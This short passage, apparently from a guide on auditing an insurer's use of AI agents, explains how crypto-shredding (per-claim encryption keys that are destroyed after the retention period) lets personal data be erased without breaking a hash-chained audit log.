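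Deletion also conflicts with hash chaining. If the insurer erases an old medical letter from a chained log, the codes no longer match, and an auditor cannot easily distinguish the deletion from tampering. The insurer can avoid this by encrypting each claim's personal data with a separate key and calculating the codes from the encrypted text. When the storage period ends, it destroys the key. The codes still match, and the log still shows that an agent did something at 09:15, but nobody can read the letter. This fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, so the supervisor should occasionally ask the insurer's technicians to try to recover a deleted letter.
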